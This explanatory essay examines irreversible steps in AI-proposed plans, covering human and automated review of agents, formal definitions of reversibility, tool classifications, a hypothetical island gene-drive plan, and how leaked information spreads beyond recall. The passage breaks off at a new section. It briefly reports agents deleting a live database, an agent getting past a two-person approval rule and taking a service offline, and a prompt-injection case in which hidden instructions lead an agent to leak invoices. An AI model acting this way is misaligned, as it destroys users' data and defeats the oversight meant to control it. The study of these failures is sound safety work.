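# Irreversible steps in plans proposed by AI, and whether they can be postponed or avoided

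## Why does it matter whether a step in an AI's plan can be undone?

A plan is an ordered set of steps for reaching a stated goal. AI systems built on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text, now write plans for almost any goal that a user can put into words, from repairing a website to controlling a disease. Either people or software may carry out these plans. Most steps can be undone, but some are irreversible, meaning that once they have happened, the people or systems concerned cannot restore what mattered in the earlier situation with the means they have. Deleting a file, for example, is irreversible only if no other copy exists.

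### Who proposes, reviews and executes a plan

A plan changes nothing until it is carried out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a model may produce a plan in one response, but executing it takes further machinery, which selects a step, performs it, collects the result and uses it to choose the next step. An AI system with this machinery is called an agent, and it can run code, send messages and spend money. Alternatively, a person can read the plan and carry it out, as a civil servant might with a plan for a vaccination campaign.

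*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, distinguishes three parties behind an agent. The developer trains the model. The deployer builds a product around it and connects it to tools. The user sets the goal and is usually the one who reviews what the agent proposes, but the deployer decides whether the agent has to wait for an answer.

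In review before execution, someone approves or rejects a plan, or its next step, before the agent carries it out. Shavit and colleagues called this "a standard way to limit egregious failures", and engineers still learn it as the normal design. Under the rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent should stop and ask if its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, if the cost exceeds what it may spend alone, or if the action is in a set of irreversible actions, such as sending emails, deleting files and making purchases. The last condition works only if someone has put the right actions in the set.

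Irreversible actions appear to be rare in practice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls (single requests by an agent to use a tool) made through the company's public interface. About 73% appeared to have some human involvement, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. These figures are rough, because Anthropic's own model classified the calls and some may have been simulations. They also describe each call separately, so they don't capture the combined effect of a series of calls that each looked harmless. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, and one likely reason is that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Long plans therefore seem to get the least human review, even though they have the most steps that could be irreversible.

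### What reviewers miss

People stop reading permission prompts after seeing many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably safe, so the company also ran a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands but let 116 through. The testers may have cared less because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the numbers to explain why it was making the automated check the default. Even so, it still advises human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.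 Users reject whole plans more often, at 39%, though they may reject a plan because it is clumsy rather than dangerous.

Closer reading would not catch every harmful step, because the harm may not be visible in the step under review. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. In their experiment, 80 people made 960 decisions about similar requests, half of which were unsafe. Participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests when shown a conventional prompt, but 24% when shown a display that stated the combined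 consequence of the earlier steps and the pending one. Most of the improvement came from having more information in any form, since a plain chronological log of the same facts reduced approvals to 32.5%, and the further advantage of the combined statement was statistically uncertain. Even with the best display, participants approved about one unsafe request in four, and a disclosure like the one in the example cannot be undone once the auditor has read the invoices.

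Real users often have much less information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

What an agent does can also differ from what a reviewer approved. An agent turns a request into a goal, the goal into a plan, and the plan into operations with specific parameters. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) notes that the final operation may differ materially from the plan it came from. Circumstances may also have changed since the approval, or the approval may cover an earlier version.

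Having another AI system review the steps helps with fatigue, but AI systems vary in how well they do it. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) had five AI models supervise agents in the simulated back office of an online shop. Before every irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor saw the run so far and could replace the action, but only once per run. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at finding the decisive mistake in a run it knew had failed, but the weakest of the five at preventing failures during a run. The experiment depends on restoring the simulated shop to its exact state before the mistake and trying again, which a real shop can't do after refunding the wrong customer. Some writers argue that people cannot check the most powerful plans at all.

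### When the mistake comes to light afterwards

A step in an AI's plan causes lasting damage only if it is wrong, it passes review, and nobody can undo it in time. The chance of lasting damage is therefore the chance that the step is wrong, times the chance that a wrong step passes review, times the chance that a wrong step that passed review can't be undone in time. Review can reduce the second of these chances, and making the step reversible can reduce the third.

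Suppose that ten commands in 10,000 are dangerous. Between eight and nine of them would run at the miss rate of Anthropic's testers, and about one would run at the miss rate of the automated check. If people can repair the effects of nine dangerous commands in ten, lasting damage falls tenfold in either case, which is slightly more than the gain from replacing the tired humans with the automated check. The ten in 10,000 and the nine in ten are invented, and in practice the commands that are hardest to notice may also be the hardest to repair. But the calculation shows why reversibility deserves as much effort as review. For the same reason, Shavit and colleagues recommend that actions people will review only after the fact should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval first.

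"Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" gives the example of a user outside Japan who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. If the user had noticed while a refund was still available, the mistake would have been only a nuisance.

Actual incidents vary in the same way. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) classified 695 documented failures and found that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends heavily on how much the agent does between points of human involvement. A journalist whom Microsoft's Bing chatbot pestered with declarations of love in 2023 could close the window. In 2025 Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's live database, and he learned of it only afterwards. Another coding agent later deleted the database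 of the company PocketOS. Also in 2025, Amazon's Kiro agent got past a rule that required two people to approve changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. The affected customers had never dealt with the agent and had no chance to review its actions.

A corrigible AI system accepts being stopped or corrected. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes the original definition, under which such a system cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states that corrigibility may not arise by default, because a system that pursues a goal has a reason to keep that goal from being changed.

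Stopping an AI system does not undo the steps it has already taken. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes one version of the problem as designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button and that don't try to prevent or cause the press. An agent could meet both conditions and still leave problems behind. Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that is switched off while arranging a five-person meeting, after it has sent two of the invitations. They suggest that the agent prepare a fallback in advance, such as a script that tells the two guests the meeting may not take place. The script would repair the situation without recalling the invitations.

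*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle of interruptibility, which requires that people can pause, redirect, stop and also reverse an agent's actions. It makes whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs responsible for reversing the effects when necessary. A database operator can prepare for this by keeping backups, but it is much less clear how anyone could reverse the effects of sharing a document once strangers have copied it.

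### A plan for an island

Suppose that a health ministry asks an AI system to end a mosquito-borne disease on an island, and that the system proposes eight steps:

1. Trap and count the island's mosquitoes.
2. Sign a twenty-year contract with a supplier.
3. Have the supplier breed a modified strain whose gene spreads through the wild population.
4. Publish the strain's design.
5. Drain the wetland where the mosquitoes breed.
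6. Release the strain.
7. Measure disease for two years.
8. Report the results.

The plan is invented, but the release has a real counterpart. A gene drive is a genetic modification that passes to more offspring than ordinary inheritance would allow, so it becomes more common with each generation. *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive* (Connolly, Burt and colleagues, 2024) discusses a type designed to spread indefinitely from a small release. *Practical Application of a Relationship-Based Model to Engagement* (Kormos, Nazaré and colleagues, 2024) describes preparations for a trial in São Tomé and Príncipe, a two-island nation of about 200,000 people off the west coast of Africa. Malaria cases there rose by nearly half between 2021 and 2022, so doing nothing also causes harm. Residents could not individually opt out of the trial. As of March 2026, nobody had released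 gene drive mosquitoes in the wild, according to *Common questions about gene drive, answered* (2026) by the research consortium Target Malaria. The consortium hopes to start field trials by 2030.

Four steps of the island plan may be irreversible, each in a different way. Step 2 binds the government to a contract, step 4 discloses information, step 5 drains a wetland, and step 6 releases mosquitoes carrying a genetic modification that copies itself. Step 6 is the clearest case. *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* observes that the rapid spread that makes such mosquitoes attractive also makes the modification difficult to remove if harm appears. Whether the other steps can be undone depends on details, such as whether the contract has an exit clause and whether the wetland would fill again.

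A reviewer who looked at each step separately could find a good reason for it. Publishing a design, for example, looks like ordinary scientific openness. But the order of the steps is a problem, because the ministry doesn't measure the disease until step 7, after it has taken all four of the steps it might want to undo.

The ministry can defer an irreversible step or avoid it. Deferral keeps the step in the plan but moves it later, after the ministry has learned more. For instance, the ministry could publish the design after the two years of measurement, or leave the wetland alone until the trap counts show how many mosquitoes come from it. It would still face the irreversible decision, but with better information. Deferral has a limit, because the ministry cannot wait to see how the release affects the disease on the island before carrying out the release. Avoidance removes the irreversible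 step or replaces it with one that people can undo, such as signing a renewable one-year contract instead of a twenty-year one. The ministry then no longer faces the irreversible decision, but it may have given something up, since a supplier may charge more under a one-year contract.

Before the ministry approves, amends or rejects the plan, it needs to establish what would make each of the four steps irreversible, and for whom. It needs to understand why a published design or a spreading gene is so hard to recall, and whether a drained wetland or a signed contract is any less final. It also has to weigh the benefit of waiting against the harm it would do while people are falling ill. Other open questions are which steps can be reordered, which could be replaced by something reversible, and whether an AI system would choose the safer version without being told to. Finally, the ministry has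 to determine when postponing a step stops helping, because it must then either accept the risk or give up part of the goal.

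## What exactly makes a step irreversible?

The health ministry needs a test for irreversibility before it can decide what to do about the four suspect steps in its plan. Automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal, has a precise test. It works well inside a computer model, but it leaves out other people, deadlines and costs.

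### A route back to the earlier state

In planning research, a state is a list of facts, such as where a truck is and what it is carrying. An action applies only in states that meet its conditions, and taking it changes some of the facts. Let a(s) be the state that results from taking action a in state s, and let π be a sequence of further actions. Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, in *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, define two kinds of reversibility over a set S of states:

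- The action a is *reversible* if, for every s in S where a applies, there is a π such that π(a(s)) = s.
- The action a is *uniformly reversible* if there is one π such that π(a(s)) = s for every s in S where a applies.

The route back may depend on the starting state under the first definition, but must be the same for every starting state under the second. An action is universally irreversible if there is no route back from any state.

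Chrpa, Faber and Morak (2021), in *Universal and Uniform Action Reversibility*, give the example of a truck on one-way roads. Driving from A to B is uniformly reversible if roads lead from B to C and from C to A, because the truck can always return that way. If no route leads from B to A, the drive is universally irreversible. They then add a rule that a truck may enter only places that are free. The route through C now works only when C is free, so the drive is uniformly reversible over those states but not over all states. Suppose there is also a detour through D, and exactly one of C and D is free at any time. The truck can always get back, but no single route always works, so the drive is reversible but not uniformly reversible.

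The difference matters most when a step destroys information. Suppose an agent overwrites a file without keeping a copy. Whatever the old text was, typing it in again would restore it, so the overwrite is reversible under the first definition. But the agent no longer knows which text to type. Chrpa and colleagues proved that a single sequence of actions can reverse an action from every state only if it involves no facts beyond those that the action requires in advance. An overwrite doesn't require the file to contain any particular text, so no fixed sequence can restore what was there. A backup solves the problem by supplying the missing information.

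Chrpa and colleagues point out that deciding whether an action is reversible is, in general, as hard as deciding whether a plan exists. That is probably one reason why people who build AI agents label actions by judgement instead of computing the answer. Another is that the computation would require a complete list of facts, which nobody has for an office, let alone a wetland.

### When restoring the earlier state does damage

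The definitions assume that nobody else acts between the step and its reversal. Suppose an agent edits a report by mistake and a colleague then adds a paragraph. If the agent restores its saved copy, the report returns to its earlier state but loses the colleague's paragraph.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested three recovery procedures on small text files in this situation. The first restored the whole saved copy, which erased the colleague's work every time. The second restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since, so it kept the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake in place. The third compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version. It removed the mistake and kept the colleague's work when the two were in separate paragraphs, but aborted when they were on the same line.

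They found similar problems in Git, a widely used program that records successive versions of a project. The command for undoing the latest version worked in the ordinary case. But if a colleague had since recorded a newer version, it removed the colleague's version from the project's history instead of the agent's, although the colleague's file survived on disk. If the agent had been in the middle of merging two lines of work, the command restored the files but lost the record that a merge was under way.

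In SQLite, a small database program, an agent created a table and someone else later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database exactly to its state before the table existed, but destroyed the added row. Changes to existing rows took effect at once, so the database's rollback command could not undo them. Recovery worked if the agent had recorded the old values and nobody had changed the same row since.

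These tests used a few artificial files and databases, in scenarios that Waghmare and Sufi chose to probe particular claims about recovery. None of the edits were simultaneous. The results therefore show that such failures happen, but not how often. They are still enough to show that restoring the earlier state is the wrong goal, because people usually want the situation that would exist now if the agent had not taken the step, with everyone else's work intact.

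If an agent posts a message and then deletes it, the message board is restored, but the people who read the message still know what it said. A planning model that included only the contents of the board would classify posting the message as reversible, because it would leave out what the readers had learned.

### Who can undo it, by when and at what cost

Whether a step is irreversible can depend on who takes it. An employee who deletes a shared folder may have no way to restore it, while an administrator with a backup can do so in minutes. For the same reason, one definition written for a lunar robot makes irreversibility depend on the robot's own skills.

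The means available for undoing an action can differ in ways that the action's name doesn't suggest. Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a web form, closed the browser tab without saving and reopened it. Text in ordinary text boxes was restored in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in an editor that allows formatting was lost in all three.

Whether a step is irreversible also depends on the time scale. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, quote the definition used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, under which a change is irreversible on a given time scale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that. A melted ice sheet may re-form over geological time, but that is too slow to help people who live on a coast now.

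*Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) defines an action as k-bounded reversible if undoing it costs at most k, rather than asking only whether it can be undone. In the paper's example of a shopping agent, every action costs 1 unit except returning a delivered item, which costs 10. Undoing the addition of an item to the cart costs 1. Undoing a placed order costs 3, because the agent has to cancel it, find the item again and put it back in the cart. Once the item has shipped, the agent has to return it instead of cancelling the order, and the total rises to at least 12.

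Even 12 is not guaranteed, because the item may sell out each time the agent tries to put it back in the cart, and nothing limits how often that can happen. Canonaco and colleagues therefore distinguish the best case for recovery from the worst case. A low best-case figure doesn't rule out a much higher one. They suggest that an agent ask a person before it takes an action with no acceptable limit on the worst case. The figure also depends on what counts as recovery. Most shoppers who return an item want their money back and don't care whether the item is in the cart again. By that standard, recovery is complete once the item is returned, and the figure is 10.

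A step's recovery window is the period after it during which someone can still undo it. The order in this example has one window that closes when the item ships, and a second, more expensive one that lasts as long as the shop accepts returns. A window helps only if somebody notices the mistake before it closes, and the user in the cheesecake example did not.

The ministry has to state who would undo a step in the island plan, with what means, by when and at what cost before it calls the step irreversible. A government with twenty years and a large budget might be able to restore the drained wetland, but draining it is irreversible for a village that needs the wetland's fish next season.

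### Two classifications of agents' actions

An agent that is about to act needs a quicker answer, and two groups of researchers proposed labels for this purpose in 2026. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use four classes:

- *No change*: the action leaves the outside world as it was, like reading a file. (Zhai and colleagues call such actions idempotent, a word that normally means that repeating an action has no further effect.)
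- *Reversible*: another action exactly undoes it. Deleting a newly created file is an example.
- *Compensable*: nothing exactly undoes it, but a further action leads to an acceptable situation, such as cancelling a ticket for a fee.
- *Irreversible*: no compensation exists, or it costs too much. Deleting the only copy of some data belongs here.

Zhai and colleagues then consider a user who changes a requirement partway through a task, after the agent has taken a step that conflicts with the new one. If the step was compensable, the agent has to compensate for it. If it was irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new requirement. They prove that no planning algorithm can avoid these outcomes. The result follows almost directly from the definitions of the classes, and it covers only steps the agent has already taken. A better planner might still have delayed an irreversible step, such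 as sending an email, until after the requirement changed. They similarly recommend that designers postpone irreversible steps and build tools that have a way to cancel.

They also ran an experiment with simulated tools, in which the user contradicted a compensable step partway through tasks such as arranging a trip. One method went back to the first conflicting step, compensated for it and replanned from there. It scored 3.07 out of 5 on average. Undoing everything and starting again scored 3.17, a statistically negligible difference, but discarded about fifteen times as many completed steps. An agent that knew about the change from the start scored 3.79. Another language model gave the scores, so they are approximate, but they suggest that even good repairs don't fully make up for learning about the change late.

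Waghmare and Sufi use five classes, each with a rule about what the agent may do without asking. They applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 software packages that connect agents to files, databases, payment services and the like.

| Class | What recovery takes | May the agent act alone? | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Yes | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Yes, but it tells someone afterwards | 5.8% |
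| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited, predictable cost | Only within a budget approved in advance | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | No, it asks each time | 7.3% |
| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible | Never | 21.5% |

An earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a complete record of it, the agent or its user can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of changes may meet only the first of these conditions.

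The two classifications treat email differently. Zhai and colleagues class a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi put any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4. Each is right about some emails. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong time for a meeting, but useless if it contained someone's medical history.

More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are in R4, whereas Anthropic found that only 0.8% of agents' tool calls appeared irreversible. The two figures may differ so much because the registry counts each tool once, however often agents use it, and usually rates a tool by the broadest effect it could have. Agents may spend most of their time reading files and making small edits.

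The labels are drafts written with AI assistance. In a check of 150 tools, Sufi rated 148, and only 75 of the ratings matched the registry. Of the rest, 67 were more severe and six less severe. Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the scale. The ratings matched for 58 of the 68 tools in R0 or R4, but for only 17 of the 80 in the three classes between. Only one of the 31 tools labelled restorable kept that label. An AI system proposed most of the ratings and Sufi approved them in batches, so the check was not independent and the match rate doesn't measure the registry's accuracy. The results do suggest that people can agree more easily on what is harmless or final than on what they could repair. The disputes were partly about who would carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change, details the ministry also has to specify for its own plan.

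### The objection that nothing can be undone

Any definition of this kind faces the objection that every event is irreversible. If that objection were decisive, sorting steps into reversible and irreversible ones would be pointless. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein grants in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that, because time is linear, someone who plays tennis instead of working has lost that afternoon forever. In thermodynamics, the study of heat and energy, Buhr and colleagues note that irreversibility is normal and complete reversibility never occurs in the real world.

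The physical objection doesn't settle the matter, because "irreversible" has several meanings and the objection concerns only the thermodynamic one. *The Concept of Irreversibility* (Manson, 2007) distinguishes that sense from a medical and an economic one. Restoring a deleted file permanently uses up electricity and time, but the owner only wanted the file back. Sunstein makes the related point that whether an act is irreversible depends on how people describe it. A government can remove a highway, even though it can't undo having built it in May. The definition of an irreversible step therefore refers to restoring what mattered in the earlier situation, not everything about it.

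The drawback of this answer is that somebody has to judge what mattered, and people may judge differently. They often don't say what standard they used. Buhr and colleagues examined 91 scientific articles in which irreversibility or reversibility played a substantial part, and 74.7% gave no definition.

One reason irreversibility might matter beyond the harm itself is that permanent harm is worse than temporary harm. Sunstein accepts this but thinks it adds little, since it makes permanence just one part of a harm's seriousness. Losing a wisdom tooth, for example, is permanent but hardly matters. Conversely, a compensable step can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. A reviewer therefore has to assess seriousness separately from irreversibility.

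Sunstein defends two other conceptions. In the first, from economics, an irreversible step uses up an option. A company that spends money on advertising can't get it back, and has given up the chance to wait and decide with better information. The second, from environmental ethics, concerns things that have no substitute, such as a species. People limit what they will pay to save a species, but they don't regard the money and the species as the same kind of thing.

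Losing options is a reason to postpone a step if waiting will bring useful information. Sunstein draws no particular rule from the loss of something unique, but such a loss seems a stronger reason to look for another way of reaching the goal than to postpone the step, since delaying a species' extinction by two years doesn't make it any less permanent.

### A refund, a death, a leaked secret and a felled forest

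If an agent buys the wrong item, the purchase is compensable for as long as the shop accepts returns and refunds the price. Zhai and colleagues list a settled payment as irreversible, which seems too strict for this case. But if an agent working for the shop refunds the wrong customer, the shop may have to rely on that customer's goodwill or a court to get the money back. That makes the refund hard to recover in Waghmare and Sufi's terms, even though the sum and the payment system may be the same as for the purchase.

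No one can reverse a death, whatever resources or time they have. Buhr and colleagues call this the categorical sense of "irreversible", and their examples include extinction. A payment to relatives is called compensation, but it does not make up for the death. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier situation or if what can be done is not enough. The compensable class has a weakness here, because Zhai and colleagues require compensation to produce a situation that is acceptable under the user's requirements, and the user may accept something that the injured person would not.

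The simple planning test fails for leaked secrets. An agent that makes a private file public for an hour and then private again has restored every setting. The step was reversible if nobody opened the file in that hour, though the owner may have no way of knowing. If somebody did open it, the outcome depends on the secret. The owner can change a leaked password, which makes the old one worthless, but a patient can't change a leaked medical history.

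Whether felling a forest is irreversible depends almost entirely on what people valued in it. The owner of a timber plantation can replant and wait. Sunstein observes that people can restore even lost forests, sometimes at great expense, but he also quotes a description of the Korup rainforest in Africa as a 60-million-year-old reservoir of biodiversity whose destruction would be final. Replanting could return trees to that land within a few decades, but not the species that had lived nowhere else. The ministry's wetland might refill within a few rainy seasons, but that would restore what mattered only if the plants and animals came back too.

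## Why can disclosed information and self-replicating things not be recalled?

Two steps of the island plan, publishing the strain's design and releasing the strain, lead to copies that the ministry doesn't control, because readers save the file and mosquitoes breed. Reversing either step would mean eliminating every copy, since a single one that survived could be enough for the spread to start again. A drained wetland, by contrast, stays where it is, so the ministry would know where to start restoring it.

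### How fast a recall has to work

Suppose each copy makes r new copies a day, and people then remove a fraction c of all copies. If the day starts with N copies, it ends with N(1 + r)(1 − c). The number falls only if (1 + r)(1 − c) is less than 1, which means c must exceed r/(1 + r). People must therefore remove more than half of all copies every day if each copy makes one new copy a day, and more than 90% if each makes nine.

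The later removal starts, the longer it takes. With r = 1 and nobody removing anything, one copy becomes 1,024 in ten days. If people then begin to remove 60% a day, the number shrinks by a fifth daily (2 × 0.4 = 0.8), and getting back to one copy takes another 31 days. After twenty days of free copying there would be about a million copies, and the recall would take 62 days. Stopping early would waste most of the work. If people removed 99.9% of a million copies and then stopped, the remaining thousand would grow back to a million in ten days.

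People can usually find only a limited number of copies a day, so c falls as the number of copies grows. Suppose they can remove 1,000 a day and r = 1. The copies then double each day, so removing 1,000 reduces their number only if there were fewer than 1,000 at the start of the day. In general, the limit is the daily capacity divided by r. Starting from one copy, there are 512 after nine days and 1,024 after ten, so the recovery window closes between the ninth day and the tenth. Hiring ten times as many people extends it only to the thirteenth day.

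The formula treats all copies as equally easy to find, which makes recall look easier than it is. People might clear public websites every day and never reach the private hard drives from which others upload the file again. The formula also keeps r constant, although copying slows down when a computer worm runs out of vulnerable machines or when readers lose interest. This slowdown helps less than it seems to in the case of information, because a file that everyone has forgotten is still complete.

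Besides removing copies, people can lower r, as vaccination does for a disease, or make the copies useless, as the owner of a leaked password does by changing it. Recalls that more or less succeeded usually involved one of these two measures.

### Model weights and trade secrets

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model without its developer. A developer that keeps the weights on its own computers can withdraw a faulty model from all users at once. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone made the weights public through a file-sharing network in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to others. Meta sent takedown notices to websites, and some pages disappeared, but the weights stayed in circulation. That July Meta released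 the next version, Llama 2, for the public to download.

If a developer discovers that a model has a dangerous ability after releasing its weights, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone switch to it. People who have the file can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. An old model matters less once better ones are available, which limits the damage from copies that nobody can retrieve, but not any damage they do before then.

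Whether a trade secret can be recalled depends largely on how many people hold it. In 2017, after the self-driving car company Waymo accused a former engineer of taking thousands of files to Uber, a US judge ordered Uber to return them. The judge also barred the engineer from Uber's work on the laser sensors in question, since a court can't order anyone to return what they remember. The recall was workable because Waymo could name the people who might have the secret and a court had power over them.

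The company RSA Data Security had kept its encryption method RC4 secret since 1987, but in 1994 someone posted its workings anonymously on the internet. The company still claimed RC4 as a trade secret, but programmers wrote compatible versions under other names. Under US law, a leak like this can also end the legal protection, because a trade secret loses it once it is generally known. The leak also let outside cryptographers study RC4. They found weaknesses, and in 2015 the body that sets internet standards prohibited its use in encrypted web connections.

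### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Publishing a repair for a software flaw reveals the flaw, because anyone can compare the repaired program with the old one and see what changed. Maintainers therefore try to keep a flaw private until everyone can install the repair at the same time. The team behind PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, had planned such a release for 22 October 2026. It was meant to repair two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password.

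The plan failed at several points within a day. According to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026), which follows the PHP Foundation's account, the flaws' identification numbers began to spread on forums and social media at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October. The team brought the release forward to 14:00 the next day. At about 20:00 on the 20th, Calif, the security company that had reported the flaws, accidentally published a video of a working attack. The video was taken down, but copies kept circulating and encouraged others to work out the method. At 07:41 on the 21st, another company, Chainguard, released the fix more than six hours before the agreed time.

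None of these people seem to have meant any harm. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that a consultant who wrote one of the first posts apologized. His contact had told him there was no embargo, and her contact had told her the same. The embargo had been lost as the information passed from person to person. Two months earlier, PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) had noted a related problem, that the private reporting form on the website GitHub has no field for an embargo or a disclosure date. Chainguard's chief executive defended the early release, saying he had consulted several researchers and had made the repair available to the public, not just to customers.

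Even perfect discipline that week might not have kept the secret. *AI Found Catastrophic Vulnerabilities in PHP, Running on 70% of All Websites* (Richter, 2026) quotes Amazon's finding that someone tried the attack on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, three days before the leak. Amazon could not tell how the attacker knew. Publicity still greatly increased the number of attempts. The web security company Cloudflare saw thousands in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by that night.

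Since nobody could retrieve the information, the remaining option was to make it useless by repairing the servers one at a time. Each server's recovery window lasted until an attacker reached it, which can be a very short time. When WordPress, the website software, was repaired for a similar flaw in July 2026, attacks began about ninety minutes later, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). Some organisations gained time by disconnecting their servers from the internet. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* lists the Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and parts of Wikipedia among the sites that went offline. Disconnection was disruptive, but operators could reverse it as soon as they had installed the repair.

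Installation was slow, however. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that 73% of PHP installations run versions without active support. According to its *News Archive* (2026), the PHP team published minimal repairs for three of the older versions, but the owners still had to install them. On 19 November, four weeks after the release, more than half of the roughly 50 million exposed servers still lacked the repair, according to figures from the company Censys in Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026).

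The damage so far looks small compared with those numbers. Three weeks after the release, ITPro found reports of millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, partly because a working attack requires details of the particular server that are hard to learn from outside. The count has since grown. Cybernews mentions dozens of compromised firewalls and a breach of a network affiliated with the US government, and Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks that installed hidden access and destructive tools. More break-ins may come to light. Repairing a server also doesn't make stolen secrets safe again, since an attacker may have copied passwords before the repair and can keep using them until someone changes them.

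### What secrecy cost

Keeping the PHP flaws to a smaller group may not have been enough, because a small group had already known about one of them for two years without fixing it. According to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026), a contract developer noticed signs of the problem while working through the findings of an outside audit from 2024. Nobody knew of a way to exploit it, each proposed fix had drawbacks, and the team could not agree on one.

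Calif began a new audit on 30 July 2026, and twelve days later one of its researchers reported a working attack. OpenAI independently identified the same cause that day, and the team then made the repair its top priority. Two years of internal discussion had not led to this, but the comparison with twelve days of outside scrutiny is a little unfair, because the AI tools that helped in 2026 were much better than those of 2024. The security company Wiz reported another way to attack on 24 August.

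This scrutiny shows that the ministry would lose something by keeping its design secret. A biologist elsewhere might find a fault in the strain before the release, when the ministry could still correct it. But the outsiders kept the matter private, so their scrutiny doesn't show that the team should have told the world in 2024. Scrutiny also takes work. Since July the PHP team had handled more than a hundred reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. Staged disclosure, in which a few reviewers see the design first, would bring some of the benefit at less risk, but the consultant's apology shows how easily information spreads beyond the people meant to have it.

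### A worm and a virus

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. He had included a check to limit the copies on each machine, but misjudged it, and the copies multiplied until machines slowed down or stopped. By a common but rough estimate, the worm reached about 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of those connected.

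Within hours of releasing the worm, Morris and a friend at Harvard arranged for an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the network was so congested that the message arrived too late to help. Programmers at several universities took the worm apart and distributed fixes within about a day. Many sites had disconnected from the network by then, which protected them from the worm but also kept them from receiving the fixes.

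Within days the worm was largely gone. The operators could see that their machines were infected, and restarting a machine erased the copy on it. The repairs also kept the worm from coming back, so the operators raised c and lowered r at the same time. The recall stopped the outbreak, but copies of the worm's code survive in archives.

Officials could not contain rabbit calicivirus after it escaped from a field trial in Australia in 1995. The virus kills European rabbits, a serious pest there, and government scientists were testing whether it was suitable for wider use. They kept the trial in fenced pens on Wardang Island, a few kilometres off the coast of South Australia. By October the virus had reached the mainland, most probably on flying insects. Officials killed rabbits around the first mainland outbreak, but within weeks the virus appeared hundreds of kilometres inland. An estimated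 ten million rabbits died in the first eight weeks.

The officials could find sick rabbits but not the insects that carried the virus between them, so they could not remove every source of infection. They gave up trying to recall the virus, and in 1996 the government authorised releases across the country. Many farmers welcomed the releases, and native plants recovered where rabbits had eaten them. New Zealand's government decided in 1997 not to import the virus, but within weeks farmers had smuggled it in and were spreading it.

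The escape matters for the health ministry because an island trial is the obvious way to learn about a spreading organism before committing to its release. On Wardang Island, the organism escaped before the government could use the trial to decide whether to release it. Australia was fortunate that many people wanted this outcome.

### How far a gene drive would spread

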